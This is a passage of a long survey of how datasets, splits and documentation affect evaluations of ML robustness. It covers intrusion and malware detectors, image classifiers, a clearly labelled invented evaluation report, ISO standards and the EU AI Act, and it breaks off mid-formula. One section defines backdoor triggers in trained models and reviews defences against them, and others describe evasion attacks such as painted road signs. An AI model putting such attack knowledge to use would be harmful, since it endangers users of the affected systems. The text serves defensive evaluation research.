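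*Data Curation and Quality Assurance for Machine Learning-based Cyber Intrusion Detection* (2021) points out that repeated records in the training data can reflect how often an attack occurs, rather than an error. They cause bias when copies of the same record are in both the training and the test set, because the detector can then classify those test records correctly by memorising them. Deleting every duplicate prevents this but also changes the class ratio, which makes the cleaned dataset an even less reliable guide to the base rate.

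Near-duplicates remain after the cleaning. *Efficient Network Representation for GNN-based Intrusion Detection* (2023) found that flows from the same user in CICIDS2017 were very similar, and that even a decision tree could separate the attacks perfectly. It advises against randomly splitting each user's flows between training and testing. Results from different papers are also hard to compare. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) tabulated the class mixes used in published experiments on CICIDS2017 and found that no two were the same.

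After Zaro's cleaning, 95% of the attack flows were denial-of-service attacks, which flood or exhaust a server, so a detector that caught only those would still have a detection rate of 95%. Only 104 flows came from web attacks, 36 from infiltration and 11 from Heartbleed, a bug in encryption software. A detector that caught all 11 Heartbleed flows could still miss up to 24% of Heartbleed flows in general, at 95% confidence. Zaro excluded the infiltration and Heartbleed groups as too small.

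### Other networks and unseen attacks

An intrusion detector's high score on one network is weak evidence of how well it will perform on another. In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026), a random forest reached 95.08% accuracy on the UNSW-NB15 dataset and 99.79% on TON_IoT, but its accuracy dropped sharply when it trained on one and classified traffic from the other. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) reviews earlier comparisons and calls such failures a recurring property of the field.

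*The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) tested detectors on attacks from other networks and found that they missed most of these attacks. But one detector trained on data without any botnets (groups of hijacked computers) reached an F1 of 0.82 on botnet attacks from elsewhere. The benign traffic in this test still came from the original network, so the false-positive rate stayed the same, though it could change if a detector were actually moved to another network.

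Zaro kept the network the same and changed only the attacks. He compared two tests, each with a false-positive rate of about 1%. In the first, an attacker altered flows from known attacks. In the second, Zaro retrained the detector without one family of attacks and then tested it on that family, and he repeated this for six families. XGBoost, like a random forest, combines many decision trees. The last two detectors are neural networks.

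| Detector | Altered known attacks caught, 2017 data | Unseen families caught, 2017 data | Altered known attacks caught, 2018 data | Unseen families caught, 2018 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 76.2% | 99.8% | 83.3% |
| XGBoost | 99.7% | 40.2% | 99.1% | 71.0% |
| 1D-CNN | 90.9% | 25.8% | 96.3% | 28.5% |
| FT-Transformer | 94.6% | 22.8% | not tested | not tested |

On the 2017 data, the two tree-based detectors were equally robust to altered attacks, but one caught nearly twice as many attacks from unseen families. Detectors therefore need to be tested on new attacks as well as altered ones. Chance can also affect whether a detector catches new attacks. The FT-Transformer caught 88.2% of unseen botnet flows in one training run and none in the other four.

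The AUC can hide these failures. On unseen port scans, which probe a machine for open connections, XGBoost had an AUC of 0.949 but caught only 10% of the scans at a false-positive rate of 1%. It scored most of the scans above most benign traffic but below the highest-scoring 1%. Detectors trained only on benign traffic had the same problem. Two of them caught on average 10.5% and 4.6% of attacks, respectively. Zaro attributes these low rates to a long tail of unusual but harmless flows.

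Splitting the data by date raised the false-positive rate on later traffic from 1% to between 1.4% and 1.6%, or about 50% more false alarms.

### Altered software must still run

The usual image attacks alter pixels slightly. They don't carry over to malware, because slightly altering a program's bytes may make it crash. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) tested four defences on two malware datasets and found that all except adversarial training performed worse than they do on images.

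Most malware detectors convert a program into a list of features, such as the permissions an Android app requests, and examine only that list. Drebin's features are all 0 or 1, and *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) describes a version with 1,461,078 of them. An attacker can usually change a 0 to a 1 by adding something to the app, but changing a 1 to a 0 means removing something that the malware may need. An attack on the feature list can therefore produce a list that no working app has.

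*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) set out a formal theory of attacks that change the real object instead. In such a setting, robust accuracy becomes

$$\text{robust}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{T\in\mathcal T}\mathbf{1}\big[f(\phi(T(z_i)))=y_i\big]$$

where z_i is a program, T is a change from the set 𝒯 of those that keep it working, and φ extracts the features. A change made to affect one feature may alter others as a side effect. The attacker usually can't compute gradients through φ, so he has to search by trying out changes. If an evaluator attacks the features directly and ignores 𝒯, some of the successful attacks may be impossible in practice. The measured robust accuracy is then no longer an upper bound on the true figure.

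Network traffic has similar constraints. An attacker controls what their machine sends but not how the victim replies, so Zaro allowed changes to only 42 of 82 features. Features must also be consistent with one another. For example, bytes per second must equal total bytes divided by duration. At first, between 74% and 93% of the altered flows broke such a rule. When Zaro recalculated the dependent features after every step, the results hardly changed. Recalculating them doesn't guarantee that someone could produce the corresponding packets.

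### Adversarial training with working files

Realistic attacks take a long time to generate. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) measured an average of 0.002 seconds for a PGD attack on malware features and 45.3 seconds for an attack that altered a working file. At those speeds, generating 10,000 examples takes 20 seconds with the first attack and more than five days with the second. Dyrmishi and colleagues therefore tested whether training on the faster, unrealistic examples also protects against realistic attacks. It protected a botnet detector, but had little or no benefit for malware detection, however many examples they used, because the unrealistic attacks changed the features in different directions and by smaller amounts.

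Li and colleagues found the same separation in detectors that they updated every month. The detectors convert each Windows program into an image. The researchers attacked them either with PGD on the pixels or with code rearrangement, which changes the program's file but not what the program does. Without a defence, PGD always succeeded and code rearrangement succeeded 13% of the time. Adversarial training against PGD lowered PGD's success rate to as little as 3.2% but did not consistently protect against code rearrangement. Training on rearranged programs from the most recent month lowered that attack's success rate to 5.1%, but PGD still always succeeded.

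Adding altered versions of older malware to the training data reduced this 5.1% only to 3.2%. It also lowered detection of unaltered malware by 32 to 44 percentage points and took 77 times as long as training without a defence. The experiment was small, with 54 to 541 programs per test, and it included malware only if all nine detectors had already recognised it. The benign files had no dates, so the tests could not include drift in benign software.

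McFadden and colleagues compared two kinds of adversarial training for Android malware detectors, both using changes that keep an app working. One used a greedy attack, which at each step picks the change that most helps the app evade detection. The other used an attack that learns a strategy by trial and error, which exposed the detectors to more varied examples. Against detectors trained on the greedy attack, the greedy attack still succeeded 35.6% of the time and the learned attack 62.4%. Against detectors trained on the learned attack, the greedy attack succeeded 16.3% of the time and the learned attack 9.9%.

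This protection depended heavily on the defender knowing which changes the attacker could make. When McFadden and colleagues trained detectors using half of the available changes, the learned attack succeeded 8.7% of the time when limited to that same half and 91.3% of the time when it could use all of them.

### Hardened detectors over time

McFadden and colleagues also followed the detectors over three years. Some received monthly updates with 400 newly labelled apps, chosen from those whose classifications were least certain. "Robust updates" add altered versions of each month's malware. The attack figures are for an attacker with full access to the detector.

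| Detector | AUT of F1, unaltered apps | Success of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.267 | 99.9% |
| Ordinary with monthly updates | 0.498 | 98.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 0.295 | 0.1% |
| Adversarially trained with monthly updates | 0.479 | 19.4% |
| Adversarially trained with robust updates | 0.490 | 0.6% |

The third row shows that a robustness score can be misleading on its own. The attack almost never succeeds, but its success rate covers only malware that the detectors catch when it is unaltered. On ordinary new software, the same detectors perform nearly as badly as those without a defence. Adversarial training raised the AUT by 0.03, compared with 0.23 for monthly updates. *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (2024) reached a similar conclusion by comparing adversarial-style training with regular retraining. The gain was minor on a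 public dataset, although detection rose by up to 10% in some cases on a company's internal data.

The last row is encouraging, but the attacker in this experiment kept the strategy he had learned at the start. That is probably one reason he succeeded only 0.1% of the time against adversarially trained detectors, compared with 9.9% in the earlier test. The updates also need correct labels every month, and Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle.

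There is even less evidence on defended intrusion detectors. Zaro and the cross-network studies tested undefended detectors, so their results do not show whether adversarial training would help or hurt on a new network. The tree-based detectors in Zaro's experiment still withstood altered attacks, possibly because they relied on features that the attacker could not change.

Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues describe a 2025 Android malware detection competition that required every entry to keep false positives at or below 1%. It tested entries against attacks on features, attacks with working apps, and drift in three separate tracks, so an entry could do well in all three and still fail against working attacks built from malware newer than its training data.

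## Collecting, splitting and documenting data

The Android malware competition tested its entries against two kinds of attack and on newer software. Most papers that propose a defence test it less thoroughly, on a few small datasets that all contain the same type of data.

### Few datasets, mostly small

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker builds into a model, often by adding a small pattern, the trigger, to some of the training images. The model works normally until an input contains the trigger, then gives the answer the attacker chose. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews 183 papers on backdoor defences. It counts 140 defences that work on a single type of data, such as images, and 20 that work on several, which leaves 23 unaccounted for. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet. About 58% considered an adaptive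 attacker.

This matters because results often don't carry over from one dataset to another, as Abad and colleagues found when they ran a selection of the defences on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. NAD did best overall on CIFAR-100 but severely reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet. Metasift stopped the hardest trigger on CIFAR-100 only by pushing clean accuracy below 10%. On ImageNet it was the only defence that worked, with an attack success rate of at most 1% and clean accuracy between 66% and 80%. Anyone who used the CIFAR-100 results to choose a defence for ImageNet would have picked NAD and rejected Metasift.

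Testing on a narrow range of data can also make attacks look stronger than they are. In *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026) examined 32 studies of attacks that change one or very few pixels. They rated only four high for dataset diversity, meaning that the data covered several domains or were large and varied. Most studies used datasets like MNIST and CIFAR-10, which they classed as low in realism. Early one-pixel attacks succeeded on up to 68% of CIFAR-10 images but only about 16% of ImageNet images. One pixel is about a thousandth of a CIFAR-10 image and a fifty-thousandth of an ImageNet image at the usual resolution. However, the review's tables are inconsistent about which study used which dataset, so its breakdown by dataset is unreliable.

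Research on how data affect robustness relies too heavily on images. Xiong and colleagues found that most of the papers they surveyed discuss data in general but run experiments only on images.

### More training data

Zimmerli and colleagues compared 36 image classifiers whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They used six kinds of alteration: random colour changes, two types of geometric mask laid over the picture, pasted-in objects, the usual corruptions such as blur, and artistic renderings. The attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the alteration. On average, it fell as the training set grew:

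$$\text{ASR}=55.53-3.16\,\log_{10}(\text{images})$$

Ten times as many images therefore go with a success rate about three points lower. But larger training sets usually belong to larger models, so this formula attributes some of the effect of model size to the data. A fit that includes both gives

$$\text{ASR}=137.67-0.46\,\log_{10}(\text{images})-12.53\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

Going from the smallest training set to the largest lowers the success rate by 13.5 points according to the first formula and by 2.0 points according to the second. Neither figure is precise, because there are only 36 models and they also differ in design and training method. Zimmerli and colleagues still consider the first formula useful, because in practice nobody trains a huge model on a small dataset.

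Data quality may matter more than quantity. The lowest success rate, 10.3%, was for the largest DINOv2 model, which learned from 142 million carefully selected images. The second formula predicts about 20% for a model of that size. SigLIP models trained on roughly 155 times as many web images did nearly as well. This comparison doesn't isolate quality, because the two families also use different training methods. Among CLIP models of identical design, those with more training data were almost always more robust.

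Zimmerli and colleagues did not search for alterations that would fool a particular model, so their results are better evidence about distribution shift than about a determined attacker. They also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on masked images, after which it generalised to masks of other shapes and at other angles, but not to new colours.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, measured robustness to distribution shift and to attacks separately. They compared networks trained only on the standard ImageNet with networks first trained on a larger version with 14 million images. Without any attack, this pre-training raised one large vision transformer's average score on ten ordinary and shifted test sets from 35.4% to 57.4%. They then started adversarial training on the standard ImageNet from a pre-trained network. Its robust accuracy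 under AutoAttack, with an ε of 4/255, was 57.4%, compared with 57.3% for a network trained from scratch. The test used 1,000 images, so the standard error is about 1.6 points and the test could have missed a small benefit. Starting from CLIP lowered another network's robust accuracy from 49.7% to 42.8%.

### Synthetic images and rare cases

Extra images seem to help more when they are part of adversarial training itself. They often come from a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into pictures like those in its training set. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) say such images substantially improve robustness. They made further gains on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet by also training the classifier on the diffusion model's internal features. Zimmerli and colleagues cite earlier work in which robust accuracy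 on CIFAR-10 levelled off near 90% as models and synthetic datasets grew, partly because some of the attacked images fooled people too.

These gains were measured on the distribution that the generator learned to imitate. *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) argues that close imitation is harmful when the data shift, because the generator also copies correlations that don't hold elsewhere. If nearly every stop sign in a collection stands in front of a shop, nearly every generated stop sign will too. The paper proposes steering the generator towards patterns that stay stable between settings, but does not deal with attacks. OODRobustBench is more favourable to extra data, which raised one model's robust accuracy on shifted images about as much as the linear trend predicted.

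Developers can also collect rare cases deliberately, but Shire and Kim's extra security prompts improved DeBERTa only on prompts in the same style. McFadden and colleagues labelled new apps each month, which worked better under distribution shift. This was probably because the apps came from the changing stream of software that the detector had to classify next, whereas Shire and Kim wrote their prompts themselves.

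Deliberately collected cases must not simply go into the same average as the rest of a test set. If kind k makes up a share π_k of inputs in use and the defence fails on a share p_k of them, the overall failure rate is

$$p=\sum_k \pi_k\,p_k$$

The earlier defence fails on 45% of one kind of input and on nothing else. That kind makes up one input in 2,000, so the overall failure rate is about 0.02%. If a tester adds 299 examples of that kind to 10,000 random inputs and counts failures without weighting them, she gets a rate of about 1.3%.

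### Training for the worst group

Worst-group training replaces the average in adversarial training with a maximum over groups:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_g}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

A group g can be a class, a source, or a combination such as stop signs at night. In practice, the training program gives each group a weight and increases it whenever that group's loss is high, so training focuses more on the groups where the network performs worst.

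Unlike rebalancing by class size, worst-group training also helps when a class is hard to defend for reasons other than its size. In the earlier example of two equally common classes with unequal spread, the threshold with the highest average robust accuracy protected 88% of one class and 46% of the other. Worst-group training would move the threshold to −0.17, where robust accuracy is 63% for both classes, down from an average of 67%.

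The method needs a group label for every training example, so it can't help with stop signs behind branches if nobody has labelled them. It can also fail for very small groups. A large network can memorise ten photographs, which brings their training loss close to zero. Training then concentrates on other groups, even if the network would fail on an eleventh photograph of the same kind.

Reporting the worst group's score reveals a failure that the average hides, whichever training method the developers used. However, it also misses failures in unlabelled groups, and it is misleading when groups are small. Suppose there are 20 groups with 50 test examples each, and the true robust accuracy is 60% in all of them. The lowest of the 20 scores will be about 47% on average, purely by chance. A tester should therefore collect new examples from the lowest-scoring group and measure its accuracy again.

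### Splitting by source or date

A random split puts examples from every hospital, camera or website into both the training and the test set. WILDS, a collection of datasets from practical applications, instead comes with splits that hold out whole domains, such as hospitals in the Camelyon17 tissue images. Leave-one-dataset-out testing holds out a whole dataset of prompts, and the time constraints in *TESSERACT* hold out later examples.

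Such a split shows whether a model depends on features of its sources. WILDS does not include attacks, so testing a defence on it also requires attacking the held-out images. Alhamoud and colleagues did this with Camelyon17, where clean accuracy alone gave little indication of the lost robustness.

The number of held-out domains matters more than the number of images in them. A test on 50,000 images from one new hospital measures accuracy at that hospital precisely, but gives little idea of how much accuracy varies between hospitals. The held-out domain also can't be used during development. If engineers compare twenty versions of a defence on it and keep the best, the score there is no longer a fair test of that defence. A split by hospital also doesn't detect problems caused by something all the hospitals share, such as the same make of scanner.

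### Robustness curves

A robustness curve plots accuracy against the attack limit ε. For each image, Liu and colleagues search for the smallest ε at which an attack succeeds, then calculate the share of images on which attacks fail at each value of ε.

The curve shows when a ranking of models depends on the choice of ε. Two adversarially trained ResNet-152 networks had robust accuracies of 46.7% and 41.0% at an ε of 4/255. The second was trained with a much larger ε, 16/255, and was the more robust of the two at 8/255. Liu and colleagues attribute an earlier disagreement about whether transformers are more robust than convolutional networks to differences in ε.

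A curve is still an average over one test set, so it can look good while the defence fails on a rare class or on images from a new camera. It also covers only one type of attack. The way Liu and colleagues calculate the curve can also hide a faulty attack. Once an attack succeeds on an image at some ε, they count that image as failed at every larger ε, so the curve can never rise. Running a separate attack at each ε can produce a rise, as it did for ReACT-CLIP, which is a sign that the attack missed some adversarial examples.

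### What a dataset form can reveal

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with written answers to a standard list of questions. The questions cover why the creators made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it is suitable for, and who maintains it. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, has a shorter template called a dataset card. It has five main sections with 17 subsections, and *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) lists them in full.

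The table compares both forms with three problems from the earlier experiments.

| Problem | Relevant part of a datasheet | Relevant part of a dataset card | Would a complete form reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each source contains only one class | How the creators obtained the examples | Source Data | Only if the author counts the labels for each source, which neither form requires |
| A subgroup is missing | Subpopulations and their distribution | Languages, Discussion of Biases | Yes for a missing language, but not for a group that the author never thought of |
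| Some training examples are newer than the test examples | Collection period, recommended splits | Data Splits | Usually in a datasheet. The card has no separate field for dates |

Even perfect forms would not have prevented the problem with pooled prompt datasets. A form for a collection of harmful requests can correctly state that every prompt is malicious, which is not a flaw in the collection. The shortcut appears when someone combines those prompts with a collection of harmless emails. Temporal leakage also often arises when a user splits the data at random, long after the creators filled in the form.

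Whoever combines or splits the data therefore needs to document the result. The most useful addition would be a table of the number of examples by source and label, by subgroup and label, and by month and label, separately for training and test data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, such a table would have shown at a glance which datasets contained only one class.

### Whether people complete the forms

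Many dataset creators leave the documentation forms empty. Yang and colleagues examined all 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023 and found that only 30.9% had a card with any text. These datasets accounted for 95% of downloads. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with a card, 86% had all five sections filled in, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads.

Yang and colleagues checked only for a heading followed by some text, so a filled-in section is not necessarily informative. Readers would expect to find out about shortcuts and missing groups in the section on social impact, biases and limitations, but it made up only 2.1% of the words in the 100 most popular cards.

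Other studies also found that dataset documentation often omits where the data came from. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) examined 321 dataset cards. Only 18% had an entry for who produced the source data, and more than half of the subsections were empty in at least 57% of the cards. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) examined 100 popular datasets on Hugging Face and three other platforms, and found that authors usually explained how to use a dataset but rarely how they had produced it or would maintain it.

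There is less evidence on whether documentation changes what people do. When Yang and colleagues had people rate the cards, thorough descriptions of the content strongly influenced the ratings, but a well-rated card doesn't necessarily lead anyone to split the data better. The link with downloads doesn't show that documentation increases them, because the creators of a popular dataset have more reason to document it. Gaps in documentation do cause researchers some trouble, and Zimmerli and colleagues name the lack of standardised dataset documentation as a limitation of their study.

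### An invented evaluation report

**Everything in this example is invented.** "Kerbstone" is an adversarially trained classifier for 40 types of traffic sign. Its developers trained it on photographs from one country and want to sell it in a second, more mountainous one. The attacker has complete knowledge of the model and may change each pixel by up to 8/255. The testers used AutoAttack and an adaptive attack, and counted an image as a failure if either attack succeeded.

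| Test | Images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | 95% interval for robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test set, mean | 4,000 | 88.0% | 62.0% | 60.5% to 63.5% |
| Worst class (falling rocks) | 40 | 70.0% | 22.5% | 12.3% to 37.5% |
| Worst class, newly collected images | 300 | 72.0% | 28.0% | 23.2% to 33.3% |
| Unseen source (second country) | 1,200 | 79.0% | 43.0% | 37.0% to 49.3% |
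| Later period (home country, next winter) | 900 | 84.0% | 53.0% | 49.7% to 56.2% |

The testers chose falling-rocks signs because they had the lowest score of the 40 classes, so some of that low score could be due to chance. To check, they collected 300 new photographs. The new score was slightly higher and much more precise, and it confirms that the class has less than half the average protection.

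The interval for the second country is wide because the 1,200 photographs came from only 30 drives, so their results are correlated. If each drive supplies m of the n pictures, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same drive, the pictures are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 40 pictures per drive and a correlation of 0.1, that is 245. Treating all 1,200 as independent would have given an interval of 40.2% to 45.8%. All the other photographs in the table came from separate drives.

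In the second country, clean accuracy is 9 points lower than on the original test set, and robust accuracy is 19 points lower. Lower clean accuracy explains only part of the loss in robust accuracy. The defence itself is also weaker, since attacks succeed on 46% of the correctly classified images there, compared with 30% on the original test set.

The table lacks the row that a buyer in the second country would most want to see, the one for falling-rocks signs there. Only six of the 1,200 photographs show these signs, and the attacks succeeded on all six. Even if the six came from separate drives, the true robust accuracy could be as high as 39%. About 100 photographs from separate drives would be enough to estimate it to within ten percentage points.

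## What standards and law require

No standard or law prescribes a table like Kerbstone's, but several require parts of it. Formal standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. The main international AI standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). In their documents, "shall" marks a requirement for anyone who claims to follow the standard, and "should" marks a recommendation.

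### Standards for testing robustness

The NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues, published in March 2025, is voluntary guidance and does not recommend how much risk to accept. It recommends that researchers who propose a defence also try to break it, and that they measure accuracy, robustness and fairness together, because improving one can worsen another. That would help expose a defence that sacrifices some groups, but nothing obliges anyone to report a score for each class.

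ISO/IEC 24029 is a series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (ISO, 2021) gives background on existing methods. Part 2 (ISO, 2023) covers mathematical proofs, for instance that a network will still recognise the car in a particular photograph when the photograph is rotated by any angle up to five degrees. It warns that such a guarantee does not extend to other photographs. Developers must use clearly defined attributes to describe the intended domain, the set of inputs the network is for, but training on representative data is only recommended.

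Part 3, on statistical methods, comes closest to connecting robustness tests with rare cases, but it is still a draft, dated 8 December 2025 (ISO, 2025). ISO records that voting closed on 28 April 2026 and lists the document as under development, so its requirements may still change.

The draft treats rare events within the intended domain as a robustness issue, for example when a German speech recogniser encounters unusual words borrowed from English. It places adversarial examples under the same type of robustness. Developers must set a threshold before the test and justify it. Their test data must be complete and representative and cover as much of the domain as possible, and they must compare the result for each part of the domain with that part's own threshold. After release, they must regularly collect new data and test against the same thresholds, which would reveal a loss like Kerbstone's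 in its second winter.

Testers must examine perturbations separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations. An attack on a snow-covered sign is arguably such a combination, though the draft does not mention it. However, dividing the domain into parts is optional, so a developer who never separates falling-rocks signs from the other 39 classes has no threshold to meet for them.

The draft's guidance on attacks is also weak. It suggests measuring the misclassification rate at a fixed maximum perturbation, with methods such as the fast gradient sign method or PGD, and does not mention adaptive attacks. A developer could use only the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack from 2014, and report a robust accuracy far above the true one. The draft also treats low entropy in a model's outputs as a sign of robustness. Ledda and colleagues showed that adversarial training makes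 outputs less confident, so a defended model can look worse than an undefended one on this measure.

### Standards for data and bias

In November 2024, ISO (2024) published ISO/IEC 5259-2, a standard on measuring the quality of data for machine learning. The final draft listed 23 characteristics, including balance, diversity and representativeness. Balance and representativeness can conflict. For example, a test set with equal numbers of all 40 signs is balanced by class but does not represent the road, where speed-limit signs are far more common than falling-rocks signs.

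ISO/IEC TS 12791, published in October 2024, describes good practice for treating unwanted bias in classification and regression (ISO, 2024). It is a Technical Specification, which is less settled than a full standard. The final draft defined data bias as properties of data that, if unaddressed, make a system perform better or worse for different "objects, people or groups" (ISO, 2024). Because the definition includes objects, it also covers data that make a classifier perform worse on one kind of road sign. Kerbstone's problem in the second country is coverage bias, a mismatch between the population in the dataset and the one the model makes predictions about.

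The table compares these documents. None is binding by itself.

| Document | Status | What developers must or should measure | Connection between robustness and representative or rare data |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 | Published March 2025 | Should measure robustness together with accuracy and fairness | Indirect, through fairness |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Published August 2023 | Must define the domain and the property to prove | Recommends representative training data |
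| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Draft, voting closed April 2026 | Must compare results with thresholds set in advance | Direct: representative test data, and rare events count as part of robustness |
| ISO/IEC 5259-2 | Published November 2024 | Measures of data quality, including balance and representativeness | Covers the data, not a model's behaviour under attack |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Published October 2024 | Good practice for finding and treating unwanted bias | Covers unequal performance, with no attacker in its scope |

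### Articles 10 and 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is binding law. Most of its technical duties apply to high-risk systems, and companies that breach them face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For a large company, the limit is the higher of the two.

Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. The data must also reflect the geographical setting of use where the purpose requires it. Developers must look for biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, and for gaps in the data that would prevent compliance. Photographs from one country would probably not satisfy Article 10 for a classifier intended for another country with different signs and more snow.

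Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. It uses the last two terms differently from machine-learning researchers. "Robustness" covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, while "cybersecurity" includes adversarial examples and attacks on the training data. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make a model fail.

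The two articles do not refer to each other, and neither explicitly requires testing resistance to attack on representative data or on rare classes. A lawyer could still argue for such a requirement. The Act defines test data as data used in an independent evaluation to confirm a system's expected performance, and Article 10 requires test data to be representative. Photographs used to confirm robust accuracy before a sale seem to qualify as test data.

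Even on that reading, representative data are not enough to protect a rare class. If one in 200 signs in the second country warns of falling rocks, Kerbstone's sample has the right proportion of them but contains only six. The duty to identify gaps in the data might require more examples, but Article 10 sets no minimum.

Two other articles provide part of the missing connection. Article 9 requires tests against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the developer defined in advance and that suit the system's intended purpose. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the developer tested the system. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe its performance for specific groups of people. A buyer of a sign classifier would therefore see an overall level of robustness, but not necessarily the level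 for falling-rocks signs.

### Postponed dates and unfinished standards

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. For uses that the Act lists itself, such as recruitment and road traffic management, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

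The delay gives the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, more time to write harmonised standards. If a company follows a harmonised standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, authorities presume that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The first draft standard, on quality management, went out for public comment only in October 2025. CEN and CENELEC have separate projects for dataset quality, bias, robustness and cybersecurity, so the standards could end up as poorly connected as the two articles.

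A standard with a European edition is not automatically harmonised. Europe adopted the ISO data-quality standard as EN ISO/IEC 5259-2:2025, but adoption alone does not create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act. The catalogue entry for the European edition of the bias specification, CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TS 12791* (2024), does not link it to any EU directive or regulation.

### Known and unknown scenarios on the road

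Articles 10 and 15 of the AI Act mostly do not apply to a sign classifier inside a car, because Article 2 leaves motor vehicles to their own approval laws. When the European Commission adopts certain new technical rules under those laws, it must take the Act's requirements into account. The same classifier could fall directly under the Act if a road authority used it as a safety component in managing traffic.

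Car makers instead rely largely on vehicle standards. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when no part of the car is broken, such as when a working camera and classifier misread a sign. It divides driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. The examples below apply these categories to Kerbstone.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
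| **Known** | A clean stop sign in daylight, which the classifier reads correctly | A stop sign half covered in snow, which the classifier sometimes misses |
| **Unknown** | An old style of stop sign that nobody considered, but which the classifier reads correctly | A bent stop sign in front of a low sun, which nobody has tested and the classifier reads as something else |

The aim is to make both hazardous categories small enough for the remaining risk to be acceptable. Engineers test known hazards directly and change the design or restrict where the car may drive. To find unknown hazards, which they can then reduce, they can drive long distances, generate random scenarios in simulation and analyse accidents. The developer must define acceptance criteria for the remaining risk and targets for the testing.

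ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies both this approach and the older standard for faults in a car's electronics to AI components. Developers have to translate safety goals for the whole car into requirements for the AI component and its data. They also analyse how shortcomings in a dataset could lead to danger, so the safety case (the documented argument that the car is safe enough) has to cover a shortage of falling-rocks photographs. ISO/PAS 8800 sets no general minimum for accuracy or robustness. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard.

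### An attacker who looks for unknown scenarios

The argument that the risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable depends on those scenarios being rare. If a particular pattern of dirt makes the classifier miss a stop sign, but cars encounter it by chance only once in ten million hours of driving, engineers are unlikely to find it and could reasonably accept the risk. But someone who discovers the pattern can paint it on a sign at a busy junction, where thousands of cars with the same classifier pass every day. The scenario is then no longer rare at that junction, and all of those cars miss the sign.

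Long test drives without an incident therefore put an upper limit on the risk from chance encounters but not on the risk from attacks, as with the zero-failure bound. Testing a known type of attack, such as stickers on signs, provides evidence about that type, but an attacker may still find a design that the testers missed.

ISO 21448 doesn't cover this case because its scope excludes cybersecurity threats. Those fall under ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 vehicle cybersecurity standard in which engineers identify possible attacks and rate how feasible each is. UN Regulation No. 155 requires a system for managing such risks before a vehicle can be approved in the EU and other places that apply it. Safety and security engineers could still each leave a painted road sign to the other team. The security team may regard it as a perception problem because it involves no intrusion into the car's electronics,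 while the safety team may regard it as a security problem because someone painted the sign on purpose.

Neither team can settle the question by adding a detector for manipulated signs. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to classifying them robustly, which is the original problem. They also suggest that organisations may need safeguards beyond adversarial testing when they trust models with important decisions. For a sign classifier, one safeguard could be checking its answer against a map.

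### The dispute over numerical thresholds

A developer can follow all these processes and still sell an unreliable classifier. They can define the domain, document the data, justify a threshold of 20% robust accuracy and pass the test. Completing the required steps doesn't establish reliability unless the standard also specifies how well the system must perform.

The right threshold depends on the use. Misreading a road sign could be harmless in an app that counts signs but fatal in a driverless car. Vassilev and colleagues make no recommendation on acceptable risk for this reason, and ISO requires developers to base their thresholds on the task, the domain and the context.

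A short calculation supports the reply. If a car passes λ signs of a certain kind per hour, attackers have altered a share a of them, and a misreading causes a serious crash with probability s, then the largest share of altered signs that the classifier may misread is

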